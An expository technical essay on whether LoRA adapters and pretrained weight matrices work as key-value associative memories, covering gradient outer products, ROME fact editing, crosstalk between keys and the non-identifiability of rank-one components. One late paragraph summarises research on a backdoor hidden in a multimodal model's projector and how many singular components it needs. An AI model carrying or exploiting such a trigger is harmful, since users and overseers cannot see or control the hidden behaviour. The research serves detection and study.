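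Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues hypothesize that this is because a worked answer makes the model absorb many details irrelevant to solving the problem, whereas a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt. They tested only mathematics, and other subjects may behave differently. But if they are right, and if the 2018 result with random labels applies here, the number of parameters an update needs depends on how much new material it has to store. A tiny adapter that works well would then suggest that the model already had most of what the task required, so it would be a poor example of inserting new memories.

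## Does gradient training write key-value pairs?

The best theoretical reason for the key-value reading is that when gradient descent trains a linear layer, each training example adds one outer product to the weight matrix, with the example's input as the key. The training history determines these pairs, so finding them doesn't require choosing a factorization. But LoRA compresses them into r components, so a component no longer corresponds to any one example.

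### Each example adds an outer product

Suppose a layer computes y = Wx, and the loss L measures how wrong the model's final prediction is. Raising the entry of W in row i and column j by a small amount raises the i-th output by xⱼ times that amount. The slope of the loss with respect to that entry is therefore δᵢxⱼ, where δᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to the i-th output. For the whole matrix, the gradient is

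∇L = δxᵀ

The vector δ is the layer's error signal, and backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, calculates it for every layer. Plain gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a small learning rate η and subtracts it from W. After many examples, the total change is

ΔW = −η Σ δₜxₜᵀ

This is Kohonen's formula, with the training inputs as keys and the corrections −ηδₜ as values. Given a new input x, the update outputs a sum of past corrections, each weighted by xₜ · x. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* traces the result to Aizerman and colleagues' 1964 work on the perceptron, an early neural network.

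The stored values are corrections, which can differ a lot from the right answers. Suppose we train an empty matrix to return v₁ and v₂ for the two overlapping keys from the earlier example, k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0.6, 0.8), with half the squared error as the loss and η = 1. The first step stores v₁ under k₁. The matrix then already outputs 0.6·v₁ for k₂, so the second step stores only the difference, v₂ − 0.6·v₁, under k₂. The output for k₂ is now v₂, but the output for k₁ has changed from v₁ to 0.64·v₁ + 0.6·v₂.

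Repeating the two examples shrinks both errors towards zero, and the matrix approaches

W = (1.5625·v₁ − 0.9375·v₂)k₁ᵀ + (1.5625·v₂ − 0.9375·v₁)k₂ᵀ

Kohonen and Ruohonen's dual vectors give the same matrix, but their version adjusts the keys and leaves the values unchanged. Here the values are adjusted, and the keys are the actual inputs.

In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) describe backpropagation as a memory that maps each input to its error. They warn against equating it with the simple storage rule of 1972, because each value added to the matrix depends partly on the matrix's current state.

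The gradient formula implies that training does not change the layer's output for any input perpendicular to every training input. Unlike the bare identity, this implication could have been false.

### Tracing predictions to training examples

In *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber used the formula to look for the training examples behind a prediction. They trained a network with three linear layers on the MNIST handwritten digits and recorded every input to each layer. Training took 3,000 updates of 128 images each, so every layer had 384,000 key-value pairs. For each test image, they computed the inner product of a layer's input with every key recorded for that layer, then added up the scores for the training images of each digit.

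The table shows how often the digit with the highest total matched the network's answer or the true label.

| Layer | Network right: match | Network wrong: match with its answer | Network wrong: match with the true digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75.1% | 49.5% | 17.2% |
| Second | 78.8% | 52.9% | 18.0% |
| Third | 84.7% | 60.1% | 20.6% |

When the network was wrong, the totals matched its answer much more often than the correct one, so they do seem to reflect something about how it reaches its answers. But comparing pixels is enough to get the 75% in the first row, because the first layer's keys are raw images, and their inner products with a test image are the same whether or not the network has learned anything. The learned representations account for the rise to 85%.

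The scores also leave out the stored values, so they show which examples a layer weights heavily but not what those examples add to the output. Individual examples could mislead too. For one image of a 6, some images of zeros scored at least as high as the best-matching sixes.

In another experiment, Irie and colleagues trained the network on digits and then on pictures of clothing, and its accuracy on digits fell from 97% to 45%. The formula still contains all the digit pairs, and leaving out the clothing pairs would give back the earlier network exactly. Accuracy fell because digits also have large inner products with clothing keys. In one case the network misread a 1 as a 3, and the highest-scoring class in the last layer was dresses, which have the same output label as the digit 3.

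Another experiment used a small language model, a recurrent network that reads one word at a time. For a test passage about a warship that began "Her principal role", the three best-matching training passages were all about warships and had similar wording. A passage about Nina Simone that began "written especially for the singer . Her first hit song" was not among the top matches. This suggests that the keys captured context as well as grammar, though it is only one example.

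The method needs a record of every input during training, so nobody can apply it to a finished model without one. Even without LoRA, training compresses the pairs heavily. The middle layer's matrix is 800 × 800, so its rank is at most 800, and it can't store the 384,000 pairs separately.

### What LoRA does to the pairs

LoRA trains the two factors instead of the full matrix, and their gradients for one example are

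∇B = δ(Ax)ᵀ and ∇A = (Bᵀδ)xᵀ

Because B starts at zero, the second gradient is zero too, and A does not move in the first step. B becomes −η Σ δₜ(Axₜ)ᵀ, where the sum covers the first batch of examples and η absorbs any averaging. Multiplying by A gives the first update:

ΔW = −η Σ δₜ(AᵀAxₜ)ᵀ

Each key is now AᵀAxₜ instead of xₜ. It is a version of the input rebuilt from the r numbers in Axₜ, so it loses any information about the input that those numbers don't contain.

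For example, suppose A has the single row (1, 1) and a training batch contains the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). These inputs are perpendicular, so an ordinary gradient step would store their corrections with no crosstalk. But A maps both inputs to 1, so the LoRA update returns −η(δ₁ + δ₂) for each of them, which is both corrections at full strength.

Adding rows to A reduces the overlap between compressed inputs, but slowly. When A is random, two perpendicular inputs of length one typically overlap by about 1/√r after compression, which is 0.35 at rank 8.

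If A stays fixed, the same calculation holds throughout plain gradient descent, and the value in component j is

bⱼ = −η Σ (aⱼ · xₜ)δₜ

Every example contributes to every column of B, unless its input is perpendicular to the matching row of A. If a rank-8 adapter were trained on Irie and colleagues' 384,000 examples, each of B's eight columns would be a weighted sum of 384,000 error signals. Deleting one column would therefore remove part of nearly every correction.

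B as a whole is still an associative memory. It adds together one key-value pair for each training example, with the compressed input Axₜ as the key and the error signal as the value. The rank r is the length of each key and limits how well the memory can distinguish inputs. It is not the number of stored items, although Lu and colleagues' phrase about inserting r memory atoms implies that it is.

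In ordinary LoRA, A starts to change once B is no longer zero. *FLORA* (Hao, Cao and Mou, 2024) argues that this matters little if the learning rate is small enough relative to the accumulated gradients. The total update is then approximately −η Σ δₜ(A₀ᵀA₀xₜ)ᵀ, where A₀ is the random starting matrix. The paper therefore describes LoRA as a gradient compressor. Compressing and decompressing a gradient recovers it, up to a constant factor, when averaged over many random choices of A₀. But a LoRA run uses only one A₀, so it loses the part of each input xₜ that is perpendicular to the r rows of A₀.

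One test used Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, and a rank-8 update to a 768 × 768 layer. Training only B did nearly as well as ordinary LoRA. Drawing a new random projection at every step and adding each result directly to W did much better, recovering most of the performance of full training. LoRA was therefore apparently limited by using the same r directions throughout training.

*On the Duality between Gradient Transformations and Adapters* (Torroba-Hennigen, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training an adapter with one factor frozen gives exactly the same model at every step as projecting the full gradient into the smaller space, applying the optimizer there and mapping the result back. For ordinary LoRA, where both factors are trained, *GoRA* (2025) offers gradient compression only as a hypothesis.

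### Random keys work almost as well

In *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models*, Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues (2024) tested whether the keys need training by freezing A at random values. With RoBERTa-Large at rank 8, the average score on seven language tasks from the GLUE benchmark was 87.2 for ordinary LoRA, 87.4 with a frozen random A, and 85.1 with a frozen random B and a trained A. Ordinary LoRA scored 87.7 when A started from the same kind of random matrix as in the frozen version, so training the keys may have helped by a few tenths of a point.

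They explain that the two factors restrict different things. Freezing A reduces the input to r features but still lets B send the output in whatever directions the task requires, whereas freezing B confines the output to r random directions, whatever A is. For linear regression, they prove that freezing A is at least as good as freezing B, with high probability, when the layer is much wider than r. If the inputs span only r dimensions, a random A is exactly as good as a trained one, because B can compensate for it.

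Zhu and colleagues also compared adapters from different runs, using a similarity measure that ignores how M regroups components. Runs on the same task from different random starts produced similar B matrices but dissimilar A matrices. Runs on different tasks from the same start produced similar A matrices, so the keys depended more on the random start than on the task.

Some of this pattern comes from LoRA's starting values, however, since it largely reversed when A started at zero and B at random. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) reports a related problem in a simplified setting, where the final A varied substantially from seed to seed when the rows of B were chosen at random.

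Later results on larger models are mostly consistent with this. Ban and Ji (2025), in *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 on classification and summarization. A stayed close to its random starting point, changing mainly in magnitude, while B accounted for most of the change in direction. The rows of A in such an adapter therefore mostly reflect its random initialization and reveal little about what it learned.

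Ban and Ji found that the similarity between A matrices from different tasks disappeared when they changed the random seed, so it presumably came from the starting values. Other researchers had taken it as a sign of shared knowledge. The finding also casts doubt on the suggestion in *Adaptive LoRA Experts Allocation and Selection for Federated Fine-Tuning* (2025) that A encodes general features of language. That paper found that adapters for the same task had similar B matrices, while the similarity of their A matrices had no consistent relation to the task.

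Random keys don't always work as well as trained ones. On TerraIncognita, an image dataset that low-rank adapters fit poorly, Zhu and colleagues' LoRA adapters reached 87.3% accuracy on test images from the training environment. With A random and frozen, accuracy was 79.9% at the same rank and 80.5% at twice the rank, which trains about as many parameters as ordinary LoRA. Full fine-tuning reached about 95%. Random keys may do worse here because the task depends on features that a few random directions tend to miss.

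Choosing A to suit the task can also help a little. *LoRA-DA* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) used a small sample of task data to choose the starting values. On a 7-billion-parameter model, this beat the best earlier initialization methods by an average of 0.3% on language understanding and 1.0% on generation. The method sets B as well as A, so better keys may not explain the whole gain.

A memory can work with random keys, as long as it uses the same keys to store and retrieve items. These results therefore do little to weaken the claim that an adapter stores associations, but they do count against treating each row of A as something the model learned to recognize, at least until someone measures what the row responds to.

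Training does add some content to the rows. From the gradient for A, a trained row under plain gradient descent is

aⱼ = aⱼ(start) − η Σ (bⱼ · δₜ)xₜ

where bⱼ is the column as it stood at each step. The learned part is a weighted sum of training inputs, and an input counts for more when its error signal lines up with the component's value. If that part grew large compared with the random start, and one kind of input dominated it, the row could become a meaningful key. Ban and Ji's measurements suggest that it often stays small.

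### Limits of the derivation

All this assumes plain gradient descent, but language models are usually trained with Adam or a variant of it, which rescales each entry of the gradient separately. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) analyses a simplified version of Adam that keeps only the sign of each entry. For a single example, the result is still an outer product, but its key is the vector of signs of x instead of x itself. For a batch, the signs of the summed gradient generally don't split into one term per example, so the update is no longer a sum of one key-value pair per example.

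The guarantee about perpendicular inputs can also fail when the optimizer rescales the gradient. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (2017) shows that, for least-squares problems, methods that only add up gradients stay within the span of the training inputs if they start there. *On Generalization of Adaptive Methods for Over-parameterized Linear Regression* (2020) studies optimizers that rescale the gradient and finds that the part of the error outside that span can grow before it levels off. Such an optimizer can therefore change the output for inputs perpendicular to all the training inputs.

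The formula remains exact in a network with many layers, but the pairs are harder to interpret. Backpropagation computes a layer's error signal from the error signal and current weights of the layer above. A stored value therefore represents the change in the layer's output that would have lowered the loss at that step, given the later layers' weights at the time. Once those weights have changed, the same correction may have a different effect.

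The keys also go out of date. As the earlier layers train, the hidden state for a given sentence changes, so the model may later look up the sentence with a different vector from the one used to store it. Bietti and colleagues avoid this in their theory by fixing the embeddings, so that each token always has the same key.

LoRA has a similar problem, because B stores each correction under the compressed input that A produced at the time, but the finished adapter reads it with the final A. Hao and colleagues point out that A can't be replaced halfway through training, since the existing B would not match the new A. If A hardly changes, as Ban and Ji found, the old entries stay readable.

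## Do pre-trained weight matrices behave like linear associative memories?

Nobody can read a list of stored pairs from a trained matrix, so researchers have tested the memory view by writing a new pair into the matrix and checking whether the network uses it. Rank-one editing does this with a single outer product per fact, and it often works well. But its formula would work on any matrix, so the useful evidence is how an edit affects inputs other than its target.

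### Overwriting one entry

Bau and colleagues developed the method on image generators. They treat the list of features that a layer receives at each image location as a key, and the small patch of features that the layer outputs around that location as the value. In one layer, the keys have 512 entries and the values have 2,304, so the layer's weights can be arranged as a 2,304 × 512 matrix.

The same key tended to match similar things in different images, so changing its value changed a whole class of objects. For example, a user pasted a rider's helmet onto a horse's head in one image and marked a few other horses' heads. The edited generator then drew hats on horses in new images.

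Suppose someone wants the matrix W to return a new value v\* for the key k\*, with as little change as possible for the old keys. A rank-one change Λdᵀ moves the output for any key k by Λ(d · k). If the old keys are the columns of a matrix K, the total squared change in their outputs is

‖Λ‖² dᵀCd, with C = KKᵀ

For the target key, the change has to equal v\* − Wk\*, the gap between the wanted output and the current one. Minimizing the total under that condition makes d proportional to C⁻¹k\*, which gives the update

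W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C measures how strongly each pair of features occurs together in the old keys. Multiplying k\* by C⁻¹ turns it away from directions common among the old keys. The denominator of Λ is a scalar that scales the change so that W′k\* equals v\* exactly. Bau and colleagues searched for the best change of any rank, and the solution has this rank-one form.

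The two overlapping keys from the earlier example, k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0.6, 0.8), show what C⁻¹ does. C has the rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and C⁻¹k₁ is the dual vector u₁ = (1, −0.75). Since u₁ is perpendicular to k₂, using it to edit the output for k₁ leaves the output for k₂ unchanged. An edit along k₁ itself would have changed the output for k₂ by 0.6 times as much as the output for k₁. When there are too many old keys to avoid, the formula can only minimize the total disturbance to their outputs.

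The derivation holds for any matrix W, so algebra alone makes an edit work for its own key. The informative question is whether the network produces nearly the same key whenever the same thing comes up and clearly different keys for other things.

### Editing one fact in GPT

*Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) applied the same update to image classifiers, for instance to make one treat wooden wheels as ordinary wheels. Meng, Bau and colleagues then brought it to language models as Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They edit the second matrix of one feed-forward module in the middle of the network. The key is the whole vector that enters this matrix, whereas Geva and colleagues give each neuron its own key.

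GPT completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". To change the answer to "Paris", ROME goes through three steps:

1. Find the key. The program runs the model on short texts that end in "Space Needle", each with a different random opening, and records the vector that enters the matrix at the last token of the name. The average of about 50 such vectors is k\*.
2. Find the value. With the weights frozen, the program searches for an output vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the module's output at that token. A second term in the search keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the Space Needle doesn't turn into something else. The result is v\*.
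3. Write the pair. The program estimates C from a sample of Wikipedia text and applies the formula.

The second step finds a vector that the later layers will turn into the right word, which requires no knowledge of how the model encodes Paris.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their own set of 21,919 false statements. An edit counts as successful if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. This criterion is argmax recall with only two candidates. They also tested reworded prompts, and prompts about neighbouring subjects, such as other places in Seattle, for which the old answer is still correct. The table gives the percentage of successes for the unedited model, ordinary fine-tuning of one layer on the new statement, and ROME.

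| Model | Method | New fact | Reworded prompts | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J | unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J | fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

The evidence for the memory view is in the last two columns. ROME's edits still worked when the prompt was reworded, and they lowered the score on neighbouring subjects by only three or four points. Fine-tuning stored the new fact just as reliably, but the fine-tuned model also gave the new answer for many of the neighbours.

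The edits had less precise effects on the text the models generated. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL described him as working with "a fellow physician" and did not change the physicist Robert Millikan's field. But it also credited Curie with inventing the first vaccine, which was not part of the edit.

### What a key covers

GPT processes text from left to right, so the key it computes at the end of "Space Needle" is the same whether the rest of the sentence is about the building's city, architect or height. Each entry in this form of memory therefore corresponds to a subject, and its value has to contain everything the layer contributes about that subject.

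*Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) used MEMIT, ROME's successor for editing many facts at once, to write pairs of facts into GPT-J. When both facts were about the same subject, the cosine between their keys (the inner product after scaling both to length one) was close to 1, and the first edit was much less successful than when the facts had different subjects.

An edit also works in only one direction. *But is it really in Rome?* describes hands-on tests of a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model behaved as if nothing had changed unless the prompt contained the words "Eiffel Tower", and a question about Rome led it to mention the Colosseum. A matrix memory should behave this way because it returns a value for a key, not a key for a value. Meng and colleagues report the same limitation and say the reverse statement needs a second edit.

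Keys are fragile when the subject's name changes. In an example from *Keys to Robust Edits* (2024), an edit that moves Slovenia to Antarctica often fails when the prompt says "Republic of Slovenia". The paper attributes this to the instability of the model's internal representations, which frequently fail the conditions for good keys. CounterFact's high scores for reworded prompts don't contradict this. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) points out that those prompts always keep the exact wording of the subject, so they hardly test whether a key still works when the name changes.

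ROME's figures are several years old, and later work is more critical of the whole approach. *NAMET* (2025) reports that editing methods are fragile when other text comes before the prompt, and that a loose metric led researchers to overestimate how well these methods handle large numbers of edits. Hu, Cao and colleagues extend the same closed-form solution to study a separate problem, long sequences of edits.

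The view of weight matrices as associative memories has lasted better than the scores. *MuEdit* (2026), published in November, still treats the second feed-forward matrix as a key-value memory and addresses conflicts between edits from different fields of knowledge. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to Mamba, a non-transformer language model.

Editing also now takes less computation to set up. MEMIT originally estimated C from about 44 million vectors per layer, which took 36 hours for GPT-J on one GPU. Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, found that less than 0.3% of those vectors, at most about 130,000, was enough. A rough summary of the old keys therefore seems to be sufficient.

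### Where a fact appears to be stored

Meng and colleagues chose which layers to edit by causal tracing. They added noise to the subject's name so that the model lost the correct answer, then restored one internal vector at a time and measured how much of that answer's probability returned. Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability in GPT-2 XL by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the hidden state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring the feed-forward output brought back up to 6.6 points, and restoring the attention output only 1.6. They concluded that feed-forward modules in the middle layers recall facts about the subject. Edits also generalized best at roughly these layers.

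Hase and colleagues checked this for individual facts instead of averages. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J already knew and edited each of them at several layers. Many facts appeared to be stored outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, yet the edits still worked. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits in GPT-J, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of its edit was −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

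A ceiling effect may explain part of this result. ROME's average success score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7% probably reflects the failures at the last layer. But they got the same result when they scored edits on reworded prompts and neighbouring subjects, and when they used a second model and other editing methods, so a ceiling effect is unlikely to be the full explanation.

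To test tracing more fairly, they also tried editing tasks that resembled it more closely. In the closest version, the edit had to make the model give the true answer even when the subject's name was noisy. Tracing still explained only about 3% of the variation beyond what the choice of layer explained.

Hase and colleagues suggest two replies in defense of localization. The first is that tracing finds where information about a fact passes through the network, while editing finds where someone can best intervene to change it. The second is that each layer adds to a running total, so a strong edit in one layer can override what several other layers contribute. They put this as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

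The second reply fits Meng and colleagues' earlier conjecture that any middle layer could store any fact equally well. It also weakens ROME as evidence about pre-trained matrices. A successful edit to a layer that didn't hold the old fact shows that the layer can serve as a memory for the new pair, but not that pre-training had used it that way. The old association may even remain elsewhere in the network, overridden by the strong v\* that the search produced.

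### Are the keys close to perpendicular?

*How Linearly Associative Are Memories in Large Language Models?* (Gupta, Sindhu and Anumanchipalli, 2025) tests this more directly by measuring the angles between keys, the vectors that enter the second feed-forward matrix, in GPT-2 XL, Pythia and Llama2-7B. Keys from randomly chosen tokens were relatively close to perpendicular, which a linear memory needs to keep crosstalk low. Keys from the subjects of factual statements, which factual editing relies on, were significantly further from perpendicular, so the memory view fits them less well.

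Results from a newer model seem only partly more favourable. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) measured 200 pairs of samples in Qwen2.5-14B and found that the average cosine between the keys of distinct subjects was near zero. But the keys for "iPhone 11" and "iPhone 16" were highly correlated, and an edit that credited Elon Musk with releasing the iPhone 16 also changed the answer for the iPhone 11.

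The two papers may not disagree, because they studied different models and probably different mixtures of subjects. An average cosine near zero is also weak evidence of low crosstalk, because positive and negative overlaps cancel in the average but not in the squared length of the crosstalk, which depends on the squares of the overlaps.

*TANSAR*, the November 2026 paper on editable memories, shows how much modest correlation between keys can harm a memory. It compares keys that point in random directions with keys that share a weak common direction and fall into 64 topics. Two correlated keys have a cosine of about 0.34 if they come from the same topic and about 0.04 if they come from different topics. A third version subtracts the average key from every key, which removes the common direction. All keys have 1,024 entries, and the values are random vectors of length one.

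| Keys | Mean squared crosstalk, 256 pairs | 1,024 pairs | 4,096 pairs | Pairs stored before it exceeds 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 0.25 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 257 |
| Correlated | 1.13 | 4.20 | 17.30 | 58 |
| Correlated, average removed | 0.63 | 2.57 | 10.17 | 101 |

Across the experiments, correlation between the keys multiplied the squared crosstalk by 4.2 to 4.5, so the crosstalk vectors were about twice as long. At a limit of 0.25, where the crosstalk is typically half as long as the value, the memory could hold 257 pairs with random keys but only 58 with correlated ones. Removing the average raised the correlated-key capacity to 101.

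The average angle between keys barely shows the difference. The correlated keys have a mean absolute cosine of 0.047 (87.3 degrees), against about 0.025 (88.6 degrees) for random directions in 1,024 dimensions. Most of the interference comes from a small share of fairly similar pairs and from the direction the keys have in common, which adds a little to every overlap. Anyone measuring angles in a language model should therefore report the whole distribution, or at least the mean squared cosine.

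Argmax recall hardly suffered. The right value still scored highest for 99.5% of the keys with 4,096 correlated pairs, four times the number of dimensions. An edited model could therefore keep giving mostly correct answers while its internal vectors became quite inaccurate. The random values helped recall in this test, though, and related facts in a real model may well have related values.

These keys are synthetic, so the factor of 4.2 to 4.5 is not an estimate for GPT or Llama. The factor applies to Kohonen's original rule, which adds up the pairs, whereas a trained matrix may have learned something closer to dual vectors. It could therefore store pairs accurately even when subject keys are correlated. Correlated keys still make it harder to change one subject without affecting its neighbours, because very similar keys need long, error-prone dual vectors.

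### Facts that depend on one another

The memory view also treats each association as a separate item, which may poorly describe knowledge with a regular structure. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, trained a small transformer on an invented world of 2,048 entities arranged in rings, with relations such as "two places clockwise". The model's internal vectors came to mirror the rings. A ROME edit that gave one entity a new neighbour distorted the vectors of many others, and the distortion grew with how far the edit moved the entity around the ring. The researchers saw similar distortions in Llama and Mamba models for the days of the week.

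ROME's formula limits how much one matrix's output changes over a sample of typical keys. It does not limit what later layers do with the remaining changes, and it does not account for which facts imply others.

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically* (2025) questions whether even unedited weights work like a lookup table. In the associative account, entities have nearly perpendicular vectors, and a matrix records which of them occurred together in training. The paper argues that this account is hard to reconcile with its networks' success at finding paths through a graph they had memorized in their weights. It proposes that the networks store a geometry in which the positions of the entities reflect the shape of the whole graph. If so, a fact can follow from the positions of two entities without being stored as a separate pair.

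### Constructed pairs and trained components

The key k\* of a ROME component is known because the editor chose it. The component's row is a multiple of C⁻¹k\*, so multiplying the row by C recovers k\* up to scale. Anyone with the original and edited weights and a good estimate of C could then identify the edited subject by comparing the result with the keys of candidate subjects. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) gives conditions under which a method of this general kind can recover the edited subjects from the weights, including when one update contains many edits.

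With many edits, the regrouping by M again makes it impossible to read the separate keys directly off the update. But it doesn't change the space the keys span, so we can check whether a candidate's key lies in that space. This check uses the list of candidates, which is information the factorization doesn't contain.

LoRA training involves no such choice of key, and the rows of A often stay close to their random starting values. Even training on a single fact doesn't have to produce a clean pair. In Meng and colleagues' results for GPT-J, fine-tuning stored the new fact in every case but kept the right answer for only 10.3% of the neighbouring prompts. One likely reason is that a plain gradient step writes along the input itself, without the correction by C⁻¹, so every subject with an overlapping key receives part of the new value. (Their fine-tuning used Adam, so this explanation is only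 approximate.)

ROME therefore shows that a trained network can use a rank-one key-value pair that someone has constructed. To test whether training has produced such a pair in an adapter, one could compare each row of A, both before and after multiplying it by C, with the keys of subjects in the training data. A row would count as a learned key only if it matched some of those keys much better than a random row does.

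## Can one rank-one component be singled out as a memory slot?

Comparing the rows of A with the keys of known subjects assumes that those rows are the right vectors to compare. Infinitely many other lists of keys and values produce exactly the same update as the r keys and r values stored in an adapter's file. The identifiability objection is that if the model's behaviour doesn't determine the components, it is hard to say that one of them is the slot for a particular item. Some ways of choosing or training the components avoid most of this problem, but a well-defined component may still not hold one separate item.

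### One update, many lists of keys and values

Take a rank-two update with keys a₁ and a₂ and values b₁ and b₂. Add the second key to the first, and subtract the first value from the second:

b₁(a₁ + a₂)ᵀ + (b₂ − b₁)a₂ᵀ = b₁a₁ᵀ + b₂a₂ᵀ

On the left-hand side, b₁a₂ᵀ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels.

Suppose a₁ and a₂ are perpendicular unit-length keys for Paris and Rome, and their values are France and Italy. The right-hand side has one entry for each city. The left-hand side has a general rule that either city gives France, and an exception for Rome that adds Italy and subtracts France. Both are reasonable descriptions of the same matrix, but deleting a component has different effects in each.

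| Deleted component | Output for Paris | Output for Rome |
|---|---|---|
| none | France | Italy |
| key Paris, value France | nothing | Italy |
| key Rome, value Italy | France | nothing |
| key Paris + Rome, value France | nothing | Italy − France |
| key Rome, value Italy − France | France | France |

Both lists contain a component with the key Rome. Deleting it from one list erases the memory's entry for Rome, and deleting it from the other makes the memory return France for Rome. So we can't tell what a component stores from its key alone, because its value depends on which other keys are in the list.

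This is the earlier regrouping by M, BA = (BM⁻¹)(MA), where M has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) shows that when A and B have full rank, exactly one M connects each pair of factorizations of the same update.

The effect of a deletion also has no upper limit. If the keys in the example are replaced by a₁ + 1000a₂ and a₂, and the values by b₁ and b₂ − 1000b₁, the update stays the same but becomes the sum of two very large components that nearly cancel. Deleting either would ruin the output for Rome. Kim proves that, depending on M, "component i" can have any size at or above the smallest nonzero singular value of BA.

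*GPart* (2026) concludes that any quantity computed from A and B that changes with M describes the factorization rather than the adapter. Some useful quantities don't change with M. *LoRA-Muon* (2026) proves that the projections onto the span of the keys and the span of the values are the same for every factorization. We can therefore tell which inputs the whole update maps to zero and which output directions it can produce without dividing it into slots.

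The problem affects a common way of pruning adapters, which ranks components by the size of their gradients and removes those with the lowest scores. Kim tested such rankings on six trained adapters by multiplying each key by a positive number and dividing its value by the same number, which left all the predictions unchanged. The adapters for DistilBERT, a small language model, had 384 components each. Of the twelve with the highest scores, a median of five stayed in the top twelve after rescaling. For RoBERTa adapters with 288 components, the median was four.

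Rescaling doesn't change the outer products bᵢaᵢᵀ, so the problem is in the scores. Kim fixed it by giving each key the same length as its value before scoring. This doesn't solve the problem of regrouping Paris and Rome, because regrouping changes the components themselves.

### Singular vectors as the slots

The SVD can provide a standard list of rank-one components. *W2T* (2026), which treats whole adapters as data to learn from, uses the SVD as its standard form because it depends only on the product BA. If the singular values all differ, only the signs of the singular vectors remain to be chosen.

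But the SVD forces the keys to be perpendicular, which is why it returned blends for the earlier memory with overlapping keys. It can return blends even when the stored keys are perpendicular. Suppose Paris returns France plus a hundredth of Italy, and Rome returns Italy plus a hundredth of France. The matrix of strengths has the rows (1, 0.01) and (0.01, 1), and its singular components are the sum and difference of the two cities, with strengths 1.01 and 0.99. A disturbance of one per cent therefore turns two clean entries into equal blends. If the France entry had strength 2 instead of 1, the same disturbance would turn the singular vectors by about half a degree. The SVD therefore works well for finding the stored pairs when they are nearly perpendicular and clearly different in strength.

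There is some evidence that the largest singular components of real updates are meaningful. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) found that the top singular vectors of the weight difference between fine-tuned models and their base models corresponded to newly acquired behaviours. They could detect these behaviours with high precision by checking how closely a model's activations aligned with those vectors. In commercial models, the method revealed training on mathematical problem solving, emoji use and prompt writing for the image generator Midjourney.

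This supports selectivity for the leading directions, but separateness is more doubtful. *ProjLens* (2026) studied a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, in a model that handles both images and text. The backdoor was in the projector, which passes image information to the language model. Keeping only the largest singular component of the weight change in each of the projector's two layers made the backdoor work 0.0% of the time. With three components per layer, it worked 75.4% of the time. So this behaviour needed several components together, even in the standard list.

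*ReGRA* (2026) removed the singular components of rank-16 LoRA updates one at a time and found that they contributed unequally to performance. A memory with strong and weak entries would produce this result, but so would nearly any other kind of update.

### Does training favour one list?

Training produced the list of components in an adapter's file, so the list isn't arbitrary. If training tended to put one item in each component, that would be a good reason to interpret the components as they appear in the file.

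Plain gradient descent has no such tendency with respect to rotations, which are choices of M that preserve lengths and angles. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, shows that if the factors are rotated at the start, gradient descent produces the same BA at every step, with the factors rotated by the same amount. When the entries of A start as Gaussian random numbers, the rotated start is exactly as likely as the original one, so chance determines which of the rotated lists ends up in the file. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, doesn't favor any of these lists because rotations leave its penalty unchanged.

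Adam behaves differently because it rescales each entry separately, and a rotation mixes the entries. According to a theorem in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026), the only changes of M that make no difference to Adam are reorderings and sign flips.

Singh tested this by training pairs of LoRA adapters that differed only in an initial rotation of A, on modular arithmetic and on character-level text prediction. Under gradient descent, the two adapters in a pair matched to within rounding error after the first step. Under Adam, they differed from the first step onwards but reached similar losses on held-out data.

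The choice of axes affects what Adam learns, but this is far from showing that each component stores one item. If two different lists of components lead to different updates that work about equally well, neither list seems to be the correct one.

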